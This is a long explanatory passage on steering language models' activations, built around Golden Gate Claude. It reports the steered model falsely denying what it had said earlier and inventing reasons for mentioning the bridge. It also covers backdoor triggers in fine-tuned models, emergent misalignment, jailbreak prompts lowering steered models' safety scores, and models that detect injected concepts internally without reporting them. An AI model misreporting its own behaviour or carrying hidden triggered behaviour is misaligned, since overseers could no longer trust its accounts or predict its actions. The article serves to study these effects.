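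Louapre took the scoring method from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in January 2025 to compare ways of steering. In their tests on two Gemma models, steering with autoencoder features was among the least effective methods, with a combined score of about 0.2 out of 2, against about 0.9 for prompting. They also found clamping less effective than adding, the opposite of Louapre's result. The two studies used different models and concepts, so their results may not contradict each other.

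Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Steerable by Design*. They steered three open models, each with about 3 billion parameters, toward 100 concepts from AxBench, using ten requests per concept. Each steering vector was a difference of average activations, and strength was measured in multiples of the largest activation along that direction in the concept's example texts. In the table, "concept" is the score for how clearly the concept appears, and "quality" combines fluency with following the request. Both run from 0 to 2.

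| Strength | Pythia: concept | Pythia: quality | Qwen2.5: concept | Qwen2.5: quality | SmolLM3: concept | SmolLM3: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.31 | 1.78 | 0.32 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 1.02 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
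| 3 | 1.07 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

In Pythia, doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 and cut quality from 1.01 to 0.25. At 0.4, the other two models had barely changed. At the highest strengths, Pythia's concept score kept rising although its output was no longer coherent language, which means the judge was finding concept-related words in gibberish. SmolLM3's score instead fell back to about its unsteered value.

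The judge was a language model, and its ratings were rough. On 150 answers, it gave the same concept rating as a human annotator 60% of the time and the same fluency rating 42% of the time. Human annotators agreed with each other 54% of the time on concept and 59% on fluency. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but a fall from 1.01 to 0.25 is too large to dismiss.

Castillo and colleagues also trained a model that had a separate input for steering signals from the start of pretraining. When they doubled the strength from 3 to 6, its concept score rose from 0.37 to 1.31 and its quality score fell only from 1.30 to 1.19. Prompting Qwen2.5 gave a concept score of 1.19 and a higher quality score of 1.70. So a model can express a concept strongly and still write well. The steep losses in the table seem to come largely from pushing activations to values that never occurred in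 training.

### Steering that does not produce mentions

Stronger steering does not always make a model talk more about the concept. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested this with the vectors of 53 mathematical concepts, such as groups and rings. The study added them to two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, while the models answered questions like "How many seconds are in a week?" Gangloff measured the effect by passing each finished answer through the model again without steering and checking how far the model's activations pointed toward the concept.

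At 0.3 times the typical activation size, this internal reading moved in the intended direction for 48 of the 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 in the smaller one. Chance would give about half. Yet in the smaller model the concept's name appeared at most 0.01 times per 100 words, with or without steering. Another language model, used as a judge to compare steered and unsteered answers, didn't rate the steered ones as more about the concept. Steering had changed the text in some way that showed up in the model's activations but not in the judge's comparisons. At higher strengths, the answers became incoherent before the concept appeared in them.

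Steering did increase mentions of a concept where it was already relevant. In the smaller model's texts about a specific concept, adding the vector for the broader concept it belongs to increased mentions of the broader concept by name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words.

Gangloff's explanation is that the direction in which a model represents a concept can differ from the direction that makes it write the concept's name. For the mathematical concepts, the two directions were nearly at right angles. For emotions, which other researchers have steered successfully, they were several times better aligned, though still far from identical. In the worked example, poor alignment corresponds to a very small *c*, so the log odds of the name hardly rise, and the text breaks down before they are high enough for the name to appear.

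In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks with single-token answers. Billa applied each model's output layer to its intermediate activations and measured how often this already gave the right answer. Across 24 pairs of categories and five models, this frequency correlated with the largest effect steering could achieve, at 0.86 to 0.91. Steering toward a continent raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering on whether a number is odd or even typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. The pattern was clear only among carefully matched tasks, and Billa did not test whole conversations.

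Other amplified concepts affect the output strongly without becoming its subject. When Anthropic clamped the addition feature, Claude 3 Sonnet got a multiplication wrong but did not start talking about addition. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward both ends of 1,035 pairs of opposites, many of them character traits, at up to half the typical activation size. With the best settings, average scores for expressing the concept in a relevant and fluent answer ranged from 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2. A model steered toward overclaiming called itself "the ultimate genius", and one steered toward helplessness wrote that people rarely escape poverty. Neither excerpt names the trait. The prompts were chosen to fit each pair's theme, so the scores don't show how often such traits would intrude elsewhere.

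For a given concept and model, stronger amplification predicts more mentions of the concept until the output starts to break down, provided that the direction favors words for the concept. The Golden Gate Bridge direction probably met this condition, because a model has few ways to express a landmark other than by talking about it. Predicting whether a concept will intrude on a particular request also requires knowing how likely it was to come up anyway and how much amplification the model can take before its output breaks down.

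## What the steered model said about itself and whether it could stop

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at ten times its maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The clamp affects a model's statements about itself just as it affects its other output, such as a pretzel recipe, so this answer doesn't show that the model's identity changed.

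### A conversation with the public version

The conversation riceissa saved contains 15 replies. In the first, the model welcomed the user to the Golden Gate Bridge and described the weather there. After the model called itself Claude and said it was fascinated by the bridge, the user asked why it was obsessed. The model denied having any "particular obsession or fixation" and said it was just trying to be helpful.

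When the user asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, the model denied doing so. It said its first reply had only described views of the bridge, and that it had "decided to be whimsical" and pretend to be in San Francisco when asked who it was. Both claims are false. The first reply named the bridge, and when asked who it was, the model had said it lived "in the cloud".

The user then proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. The model broke the rule while accepting it, by promising not to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge", and broke it again in the next reply. The third reply, an answer to "how are you doing today?", named neither but talked about low fog and marine winds in "the bay area". The fourth mentioned San Francisco again. When the user pointed this out, the model said it "couldn't resist".

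The model did no better in two more rounds. In the second, it refused to say where it was, explaining that this "would involve discussing the iconic bridge". It then denied having mentioned San Francisco, although it had mentioned the city one reply earlier. In the third, it said it was on the Pacific coast with the bridge to the west, and finally said it would "embrace" the subject.

Of the 15 replies, 14 named the city or the bridge. That figure overstates the problem, because the user had often just named one of them, and an ordinary model might also repeat a forbidden name when agreeing to avoid it. But six of the user's messages named neither, and five of the replies to those messages still named at least one. Nobody ran the same conversation with the ordinary model for comparison.

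### Why the model called itself the bridge

The model may have mentioned the bridge because it had no ready answer to a question about its physical form. The natural answer to such a question is a physical object, and the clamp had made the bridge far more likely than any other. If so, the model should bring up the bridge when asked about its shape, appearance or location. It should still give its usual answer to "who are you?", because its training as an assistant taught it a fixed reply with a name and a maker.

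Alternatively, the clamp may have made the model represent its own character as the bridge. If so, it should answer every question as the bridge and should not call itself Claude.

The model may also have been playing a role. Language models learn to continue a text in the voice in which it began, so after several sentences about fog and towers, a model could plausibly continue as if the bridge were speaking. If so, the model should claim to be the bridge more often as text about the bridge builds up, and the frequency should also depend on how the conversation started.

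The transcript fits the first explanation best. riceissa asked "who are you?" twice, the second time after seven replies full of fog and bridges. Both times, the model said that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, with no physical form. Its stated location changed from the cloud to the Pacific coast, and the earlier text may have contributed to that. But the model already spoke as if from the bridge in its first reply, so a role that developed during the conversation cannot be the whole explanation. This is only one conversation, and the public clamp may have been weaker than the one in the paper.

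Louapre's Eiffel Tower model gives mixed evidence on whether it took itself to be the tower. When the blog AI Weirdness asked about its physical form, it answered "Tower-like shape" and gave a height of 50 meters, far shorter than the real tower. It then said it was not there to talk about its own design, and described the Eiffel Tower as a landmark that French engineers had built. A model that took itself to be the tower would probably not describe it this way. In Louapre's own tests, however, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was. Having a standard answer to that question evidently does not always prevent steering from changing the answer, at least in a small model.

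Other experiments show that steering can change the persona Claude 3 Sonnet adopts. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on many different prompts formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. In ordinary text, it seemed to represent dialogue and the notion of assistants. When they clamped it to −2 times its maximum, the model dropped its assistant persona and answered more like a human. The second explanation is therefore possible, but applying it to the bridge would require evidence that clamping the bridge feature also disturbs the assistant feature, and the team published no such measurement.

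The team also looked for features that were active when a user asked the model about itself, leaving out those also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment and ghosts. The team concluded that the model's representation of its assistant persona draws on common stories about AI and is heavily humanized. It also warned against reading too much into this, since a model might use a feature for emotions when writing that it has none. If the model represents itself through many features like these, clamping the bridge feature probably adds to that representation without replacing it.

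An experiment with a feature for hatred and slurs supports the same conclusion. When researchers clamped the feature at 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for the abuse. In one passage, it called itself "clearly biased" and wrote that it "should be eliminated from the internet". The researchers found this unnerving, partly because it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". The assistant character may have persisted despite the clamp and kept objecting to what the model had written. But the objections were hateful too (the model called itself "a deplorable bot"), so the feature may have produced both the abuse and the self-criticism by making the model hateful toward itself as well as others.

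Later research on persona directions, which are steering directions for character traits, shows that the second and third explanations can overlap. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, steering and prompt examples add to the same log odds, so a shift in the model's character and a role suggested by the text can have the same effect on an answer. But a bridge is an object, not a trait, so it is less clear that amplifying its direction would change the model's character.

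Researchers may eventually be able to recognize role-play from a model's activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of internal patterns, called the J-space, that each make the model more likely to say a particular word later. When Claude plays another character, the patterns for "fictional" and "disclaimer" become active at the start of each turn. If they were also active in a model that claimed to be a bridge, that would favor the third explanation. Anthropic's post does not describe such a test, and Claude 3 Sonnet, a much older model, may not have had these signals.

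On present evidence, the bridge most likely filled a gap in the answer in the paper's example. Earlier text about the bridge probably strengthens the effect in long conversations.

### The reasons the model gave

The model mentioned the bridge because of the clamp, but it told riceissa that it was being whimsical or informative. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests how such invented reasons could arise. The experiment used concept injection, a kind of steering in which the researcher adds a vector for a known concept to the model's activations and then asks the model about its internal state.

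In this experiment, a Claude model read a sentence and was asked what word came to mind. The researcher filled in the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. If the researcher also injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the answer did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to check its earlier activations to decide whether a word was its own, and an injection at the right point can make it wrongly accept the word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, but many of the others showed it too.

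Golden Gate Claude's clamp was active at every token, including those before each mention of the bridge. If Claude 3 Sonnet made a similar check, it would have found the bridge in its earlier activations and had no reason to call the mention a mistake. This is speculative. Training a model to give helpful answers could also teach it to supply a plausible reason whenever a user asks for one, without any check.

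### Whether a model can notice an injected concept

Golden Gate Claude sometimes noticed that an answer had gone wrong. *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes a user who asked for an apple pie recipe that didn't mention the bridge. The model managed a few steps, then wrote that after 30 minutes of baking "the iconic orange bridge will come into view". It added "Whoops, let me start over…" and said that it could not picture making an apple pie without the bridge. According to the article, the model seemed unaware of its strangeness most of the time. The exceptions led Lindsey to wonder whether a model could also detect the internal cause of such a slip.

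This is a much harder task. A model can find a bridge in its recipe by reading the recipe. To count as introspection, Lindsey requires a self-report to meet four conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the internal state it describes.
- That influence does not run through the model's own earlier output.
- The model has registered the state as its own before reporting it.

The apple pie example probably fails the third condition. The fourth rules out a model that starts a sentence with "I am thinking about" and finishes it with whatever word the injection made likely. Lindsey could not test the fourth condition directly, so the main experiment uses a question that the injected concept does not answer by itself.

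In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. To make a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. The injection started just before the question and continued throughout the answer. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and identified the concept correctly. Another Claude model graded the answers.

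Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 random words, using the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, and the other Claude models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, did worse. Base models, which have only been pretrained, reported many injections that had not happened and did no better than chance overall.

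The result depended heavily on the injection's strength, measured as a multiple of the concept vector, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. Weaker injections usually went unnoticed. Sometimes the model denied an injection that was visibly affecting its answer. In one case it said it detected nothing, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated the answer. With "vegetables" injected, the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and the strongest injections produced garbled text. The injection therefore had to be strong enough for the model to notice the concept, but weak enough that the model could still discuss it. Injections at later layers sometimes had a delayed effect. In one example, the model denied an injection, used the word "amphitheaters" in its denial, said this was odd, and corrected itself.

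Lindsey tested whether an injection makes the model more likely to say yes in general. It did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers no. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it talk about the concept. When the model was allowed to talk about a concept of its choice after answering no, the detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

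The model could also detect an injected vector without identifying it. Random vectors, which stand for no known concept, led it to report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were much stronger than the concept vectors. The words it named in those trials followed no pattern.

These rates are probably too high for Golden Gate Claude, because its users did not explain concept injection to it. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested it had recognized the injected concept. Opus 4.1 was also best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and a bridge is a concrete object.

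### Replications in other models

It is unclear how far these results apply to models other than Claude. An independent researcher repeated the main experiment on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, a large open model from Meta, using two of Lindsey's concepts, love and text in capital letters. No answer met all the conditions in 400 trials with injections at five strengths, and the model gave no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. It wrote normally at low strengths but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. A finer search around the strength where this changed, and tests at other layers, found no setting at which the model named the concept while writing normally.

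That is 80 trials at each strength. If Llama had matched Claude's 20% at even one strength, a complete failure would be extremely unlikely. But two concepts are a small sample, and both may be unusually hard for Llama. The researcher also ran the model at reduced numerical precision to save money, which could have disturbed its activations. They tentatively concluded that the ability comes from something in Anthropic's training and does not appear in every large assistant model.

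A model might also detect an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model denied the injection when asked, but its intermediate activations, decoded into words, showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

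The document also helped the model identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The information its answers carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Answers that were always right would carry about 3.2 bits if the nine concepts were equally likely, so the model was still often wrong.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) may explain how a model could detect an injected concept without reporting it. Some features carry evidence of an injection, while others act as gates that control whether this evidence reaches the output. Suppressing the gates made reports of injections more common. The failed replication looked only at Llama 3.1 405B's answers, so the model could have detected the concepts internally and not reported them.

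Another, more skeptical explanation, based on tests of several open models, attributes the apparent introspection to entropy shifts and context leakage. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Roughly, on this account, an injection makes the model less certain, so it denies the injection less reliably, and the concept leaks into the text without the model recognizing anything. Lindsey's control with unrelated questions is some evidence against this in Opus 4.1, where uncertainty alone did not produce more yes answers. But the skeptical tests included no Claude model, and only Anthropic can run them on one.

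Anthropic has since reported further positive results in its work on the J-space. When it injected the pattern for "lightning" while Claude was reading the question, Claude reported that the injected thought was about lightning. Anthropic says the result held for many concepts, but its post gives no detection rate.

### Holding a concept without mentioning it

A model may be unable to keep a concept out of its answer even when it detects that concept. AI Weirdness reproduces a screenshot, which it could not verify, in which a user asks Golden Gate Claude for a pancake recipe that doesn't mention bridges. The model agreed, but recommended the views from the Golden Gate Bridge before starting the recipe.

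Models can sometimes keep an active concept out of their output. In another of Lindsey's experiments, models were told to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". All the Claude models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, though most still represented it somewhat in the second case.

By the last layer, the representation had faded to its normal level in Opus 4.1, so it had practically no effect on the output, but it was still elevated in the Claude 3 models. Lindsey compares this elevated representation to a "motor impulse", as if the word were on its way to being spoken. Golden Gate Claude was a Claude 3 model, so it may have been worse than newer models at keeping an active concept out of its output. The comparison is only suggestive, because this experiment used a prompt rather than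 a clamp.

According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), Anthropic later told a newer Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence, and Claude copied the sentence. In similar tests, Anthropic found that telling Claude not to think about something made the concept more active than never mentioning it. The patterns for "damn" and "failure" often became active at the same time, which the company interprets as Claude recognizing its own lapse.

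Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had more trouble keeping the concept out of the sentence it was copying. In a replication of Lindsey's experiment, it failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 cases when told to think about a concept, usually because it worked the concept into the sentence. When told not to think about the concept, it failed in only 4 of 2,500.

Injected concepts do not always disrupt a task. Lindsey injected a concept while a model was reading an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name a word it was thinking about. All the Claude models did both tasks well above chance. But the injection applied only to the sentence, not to the model's answer. Golden Gate Claude's clamp was on while it wrote, so only the layers after the clamp could counteract it.

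### Returning to the subject under steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model recovers while the steering is still on. They asked five open models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them toward unrelated autoencoder features at every token of the answer. For each feature, they set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored the text before and after them.

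The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, restarted in 7.4% of its answers and did better than its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. In one example, the researchers steered the 70B model toward body positions while it explained probability. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and started over. The second attempt scored 75, up from 0, although it included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

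As with detection, recovery was most common at intermediate strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover. The rates leave out any model that returned to the subject without saying so.

When the prompt told the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, and restarts that led to a better answer rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The model tried to recover more often, but only about half of its restarts succeeded, with or without the instruction. riceissa's game used a similar instruction and had a similar result. The model admitted its slips and promised to do better, then mentioned the bridge again.

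McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether the model had to detect the steering to restart. They took the openings of steered answers that had gone off-topic and let the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched test with steering. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% with steering. The off-topic text alone was therefore enough to trigger a restart. In the same way, the bridge in the text of its apple pie recipe is enough to explain Golden Gate Claude's "Whoops".

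It is harder to explain why the model stayed on the subject after correcting itself. The team took 447 answers in which the steered model had recovered and compared three ways of continuing under the same steering. The continuation scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage the model had written without steering, while the text that originally followed the model's own correction scored 54.5. Having relevant text to continue from thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from internal processes that counteract the steering.

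There is some evidence that internal processes contribute to the restarts. The team identified 26 features that distinguished answers matching their question from answers to a different question. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts by 25%, while zeroing random features did not reduce successful recoveries. The researchers do not claim to have found a monitoring system, because the features were mixed, and some seemed to relate more to the structure of a conversation than to its subject.

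They also tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B to correct itself by fine-tuning it on answers that began off-topic, admitted the mistake and then fixed it. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The researchers had not steered the model during this training, so it had never practiced staying on topic under steering.

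## How installing a target by training differs from steering

Anthropic clamped the bridge feature after Claude 3 Sonnet finished training, so training never adjusted the network's weights to the clamp. If Anthropic had instead trained the model to favor the bridge, the result would have depended on the training data. Training on a single narrow subject often shifts a model's activations in nearly the same way on every input, and the result can resemble steering.

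### The two procedures compared

| | Golden Gate Claude's clamp | Fine-tuning toward a target |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Activations at one layer, while the model runs | Weights, and through them the activations |
| What sets the strength | A number the researchers choose | The data or rewards, the learning rate and the length of training |
| Dependence on context | Almost none | As much as the training teaches |
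| Irrelevant mentions | No penalty | A penalty, if the data include cases where the target should not come up |
| Rest of the network | Stays as it was | Can adapt, where its weights are trainable |
| How to undo it | Switch it off | Restore the old weights or train further |

Steering a model's activations can have the same effect as editing its weights. A layer typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then adds a constant vector, the bias. As *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out, adding a steering vector to the result is the same as changing the bias. Anthropic could therefore have made a fixed push toward the bridge permanent by editing a few weights, without any training, and users would have seen much the same strange behavior.

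*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) showed that small weight changes have nearly the same effect on a layer as suitable changes to its activations. On average, trained activation changes came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trainable parameters. But those changes were functions of the input, not a fixed vector. The more important difference between Golden Gate Claude and a trained model is therefore how the change comes about.

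A researcher picks the strength of a clamp and can try another value a minute later. Fine-tuning has no equivalent setting, so Castillo and colleagues could report only one fine-tuned result per model instead of a curve. Imitation training also has a natural stopping point, because further training changes the model little once it gives the example answers a high probability. The examples are normally fluent text, so the training doesn't push the model toward strings like "E E E E E". Training by reward may lack this stopping point if the reward keeps rising with the behavior.

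Imitation training can penalize irrelevant mentions through its loss, which is the sum, over an example's tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model moves a share *p* of its probability to the bridge where the example has something else, and takes it proportionally from all other words, the loss at that token rises by −log(1 − *p*). In the earlier invented example, a 0.8% chance per token was enough to put the bridge in 91% of 300-token answers. On an ordinary 300-token pretzel recipe, the same 0.8% would add about 2.4 to the loss, making the correct recipe about 11 times less likely under the model. Training on such recipes would therefore discourage irrelevant mentions fairly strongly. If the data contain only texts about the bridge, there is no such penalty.

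Steering can account for context and side effects. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that learns from examples how to adjust the steering to the context. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé fitted steering vectors to make models refuse fewer harmless requests. They included harmful requests with refusals as counterexamples, so that the vectors would leave those refusals in place. This mostly worked on plain harmful requests, but not on the same requests in an unfamiliar form. When they added jailbreak prompts, texts designed to get around a model's refusals, the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the method.

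Goyal and Daumé also point out that in the AxBench benchmark, models are supposed to include a concept even when it is unrelated to the question. A high score for mentioning the concept therefore partly reflects intrusion.

The clamp left the later layers unchanged, but full fine-tuning can change them too. They could learn, for example, to let a preference for the bridge affect travel advice but not recipes. This is less likely in the many experiments where researchers train only a small add-on to the network.

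Developers can remove steering instantly, an advantage noted in *From Weights to Activations*. A developer who kept the old weights can undo fine-tuning just as completely, but loses whatever else the training taught. Training a target away is less predictable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) made models misaligned through narrow fine-tuning and then tried to reverse the misalignment. A few good examples seemed to erase it almost at once, but this was largely because response lengths differed between the datasets. When the lengths were similar, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

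Steering against a trained habit may also go wrong. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones.

### The constant part of a trained change

Let *h*(*x*) be the activation vector at some layer when the original model reads the input *x*, and let *h*′(*x*) be the vector at the same place after fine-tuning. The change is

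Δ(*x*) = *h*′(*x*) − *h*(*x*).

Steering with a fixed vector *v* gives Δ(*x*) = *v* for every input. Clamping does nearly the same on text unrelated to the bridge. After training, Δ(*x*) can vary with the input. To see how much it varies, take a large sample of inputs that have nothing to do with the target, call the average change over them *m*, and write

Δ(*x*) = *m* + *r*(*x*).

The remainder *r*(*x*) averages to zero over the unrelated inputs, but it can be large on inputs where the target is relevant. Adding *m* alone to the original model would be ordinary steering, so *m* is the part of a trained change that can make the target intrude everywhere, as it did in Golden Gate Claude.

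Suppose a company trains two models to favor the bridge. In the first, training adds a push of 10 (the numbers are invented) in the bridge direction on questions about San Francisco and 0 on everything else, so *m* is 0. In the second, it adds 10 on questions about San Francisco and 9 on everything else, so *m* is 9. Both models would give similar answers about San Francisco, so you couldn't distinguish them with a test limited to that subject, but the second might also mention the bridge in a pretzel recipe.

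Over the unrelated inputs, the average squared length of the change splits neatly:

average of ‖Δ(*x*)‖² = ‖*m*‖² + average of ‖*r*(*x*)‖²

Dividing ‖*m*‖² by the left side gives the share of the change that is constant. This share is 1 for steering with a fixed vector and 0 for a change with no constant part.

A large constant share may not lead to intrusion, because the push may be too weak to produce mentions or may point in a direction that doesn't favor words for the target, as with the mathematical concepts that Gangloff studied. Intrusion can also occur when the share is zero, because *r*(*x*) can be large on a few unrelated inputs and cancel out in the average. The value of *m* also depends on the layer, the token position and the sample of inputs.

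### Fine-tuning that acts like a fixed vector

Most of the evidence comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), an efficient form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. If *z* is the input to a weight matrix, the add-on contributes *BAz*, apart from a scaling factor. The matrix *A* reduces *z* to *r* numbers, where *r* is the rank, and *B* turns these numbers back into a full vector. At rank 1, *Az* is a single number, so the add-on always pushes along the same line, whereas at rank 64 it can push in 64 independent directions.

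Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, used rank 64 on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They studied models that learn more than their training data explicitly state. In one task, they trained the model to always choose the riskier of two options, without labeling that option as risky, and then tested whether the model could identify itself as risk-seeking.

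For this task, an add-on at a single middle layer worked as well as add-ons at every layer. The team recorded the vector that this add-on contributed at 20 tokens of a training example about choosing options and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. It then computed the cosine similarity of all 780 pairs of vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Nearly all the absolute values were close to 1, so the add-on pushed along one line in both texts, although it could have used 64 directions.

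Because the absolute values ignore the sign, they would be close to 1 even if the push kept reversing, in which case the average *m* could be zero. The size of the push could also vary with the input. Wang and colleagues partly addressed these possibilities in another experiment, where they averaged the add-on's contributions on a training example and gave the original model the resulting fixed vector. On a task about learning an unnamed mathematical function, this reproduced some of the learned behavior, though less reliably than the add-on itself.

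The researchers also trained fixed vectors from scratch. These did as well as LoRA or better on all but one kind of task. But in the tasks about functions and cities, they added the vector only at the code name the model was learning about, so they had already decided where the vector was relevant.

The remaining task involved a backdoor, a trigger in the prompt that switches on a trained behavior. The model had to take risks when the trigger was present and play safe otherwise. The team added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector probably changed what the last token attended to, so that it picked up a risk signal from the trigger when there was one. A constant change in the activations can therefore produce behavior that depends on context, so finding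 a large *m* inside a model isn't enough to predict that the model will be obsessive.

These results come from one model and from tasks that each taught a single idea. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in models with emergent misalignment, which is broadly bad behavior after training on a narrow kind of bad example. The models' activations shifted in moderately to highly similar ways on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts.

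Training by reward may rely on the constant part even more than imitation does. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) tests this in image and video models. In one model, fixed vectors recovered 111.9% of the improvement from reward training, while an add-on of the same size that could respond to the input recovered 69.7%. When models learned from examples to depict particular fictional people, fixed vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain, and the add-on did better. A reward for better pictures probably applies to almost every picture, so a constant change suits it well. A reward tied to a rare situation might have a different effect, and language models might also differ.

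### The traces that narrow training leaves

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured something very close to *m*. They studied 33 fine-tuned models built from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a love of cats. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

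The average difference often showed what the training was about. When the researchers decoded it into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to that subject, depending on the model and the kind of training. They also amplified the difference and added it back while the model answered ordinary requests. When they asked the model trained to love cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

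To measure how much the traces revealed, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With the traces and five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad subject in 91% of cases. Without the traces, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Anyone could have identified Golden Gate Claude's subject from a single answer, but 50 questions were usually not enough to identify the subject of these models. Their activations contained a constant trace of the target, but in most cases it was apparently too weak to show up clearly in conversation. The researchers had to amplify it to get behavior like Golden Gate Claude's.

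Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about baking cakes, a constant push toward cakes improves the model's predictions on all of them, and the data contains no other text on which the push would make predictions worse. To test this, they removed only the fine-tuned model's change along the trace. In all three models, predictions on the training data got worse. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two models. In the third, they got slightly worse, but no more than when the team removed the change along an arbitrary direction.

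Broad training seems to differ from narrow training, since ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. The researchers therefore warn against treating narrowly trained models as stand-ins for normal ones. For a company that wants to install a target, the result suggests including it in broad training instead of adding it at the end with a small, uniform dataset.

### Chocolate and owls

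In two well-known experiments, researchers trained a target into a model. Both provide evidence about whether a target appears unprompted, but neither measured how often it came up on unrelated subjects.

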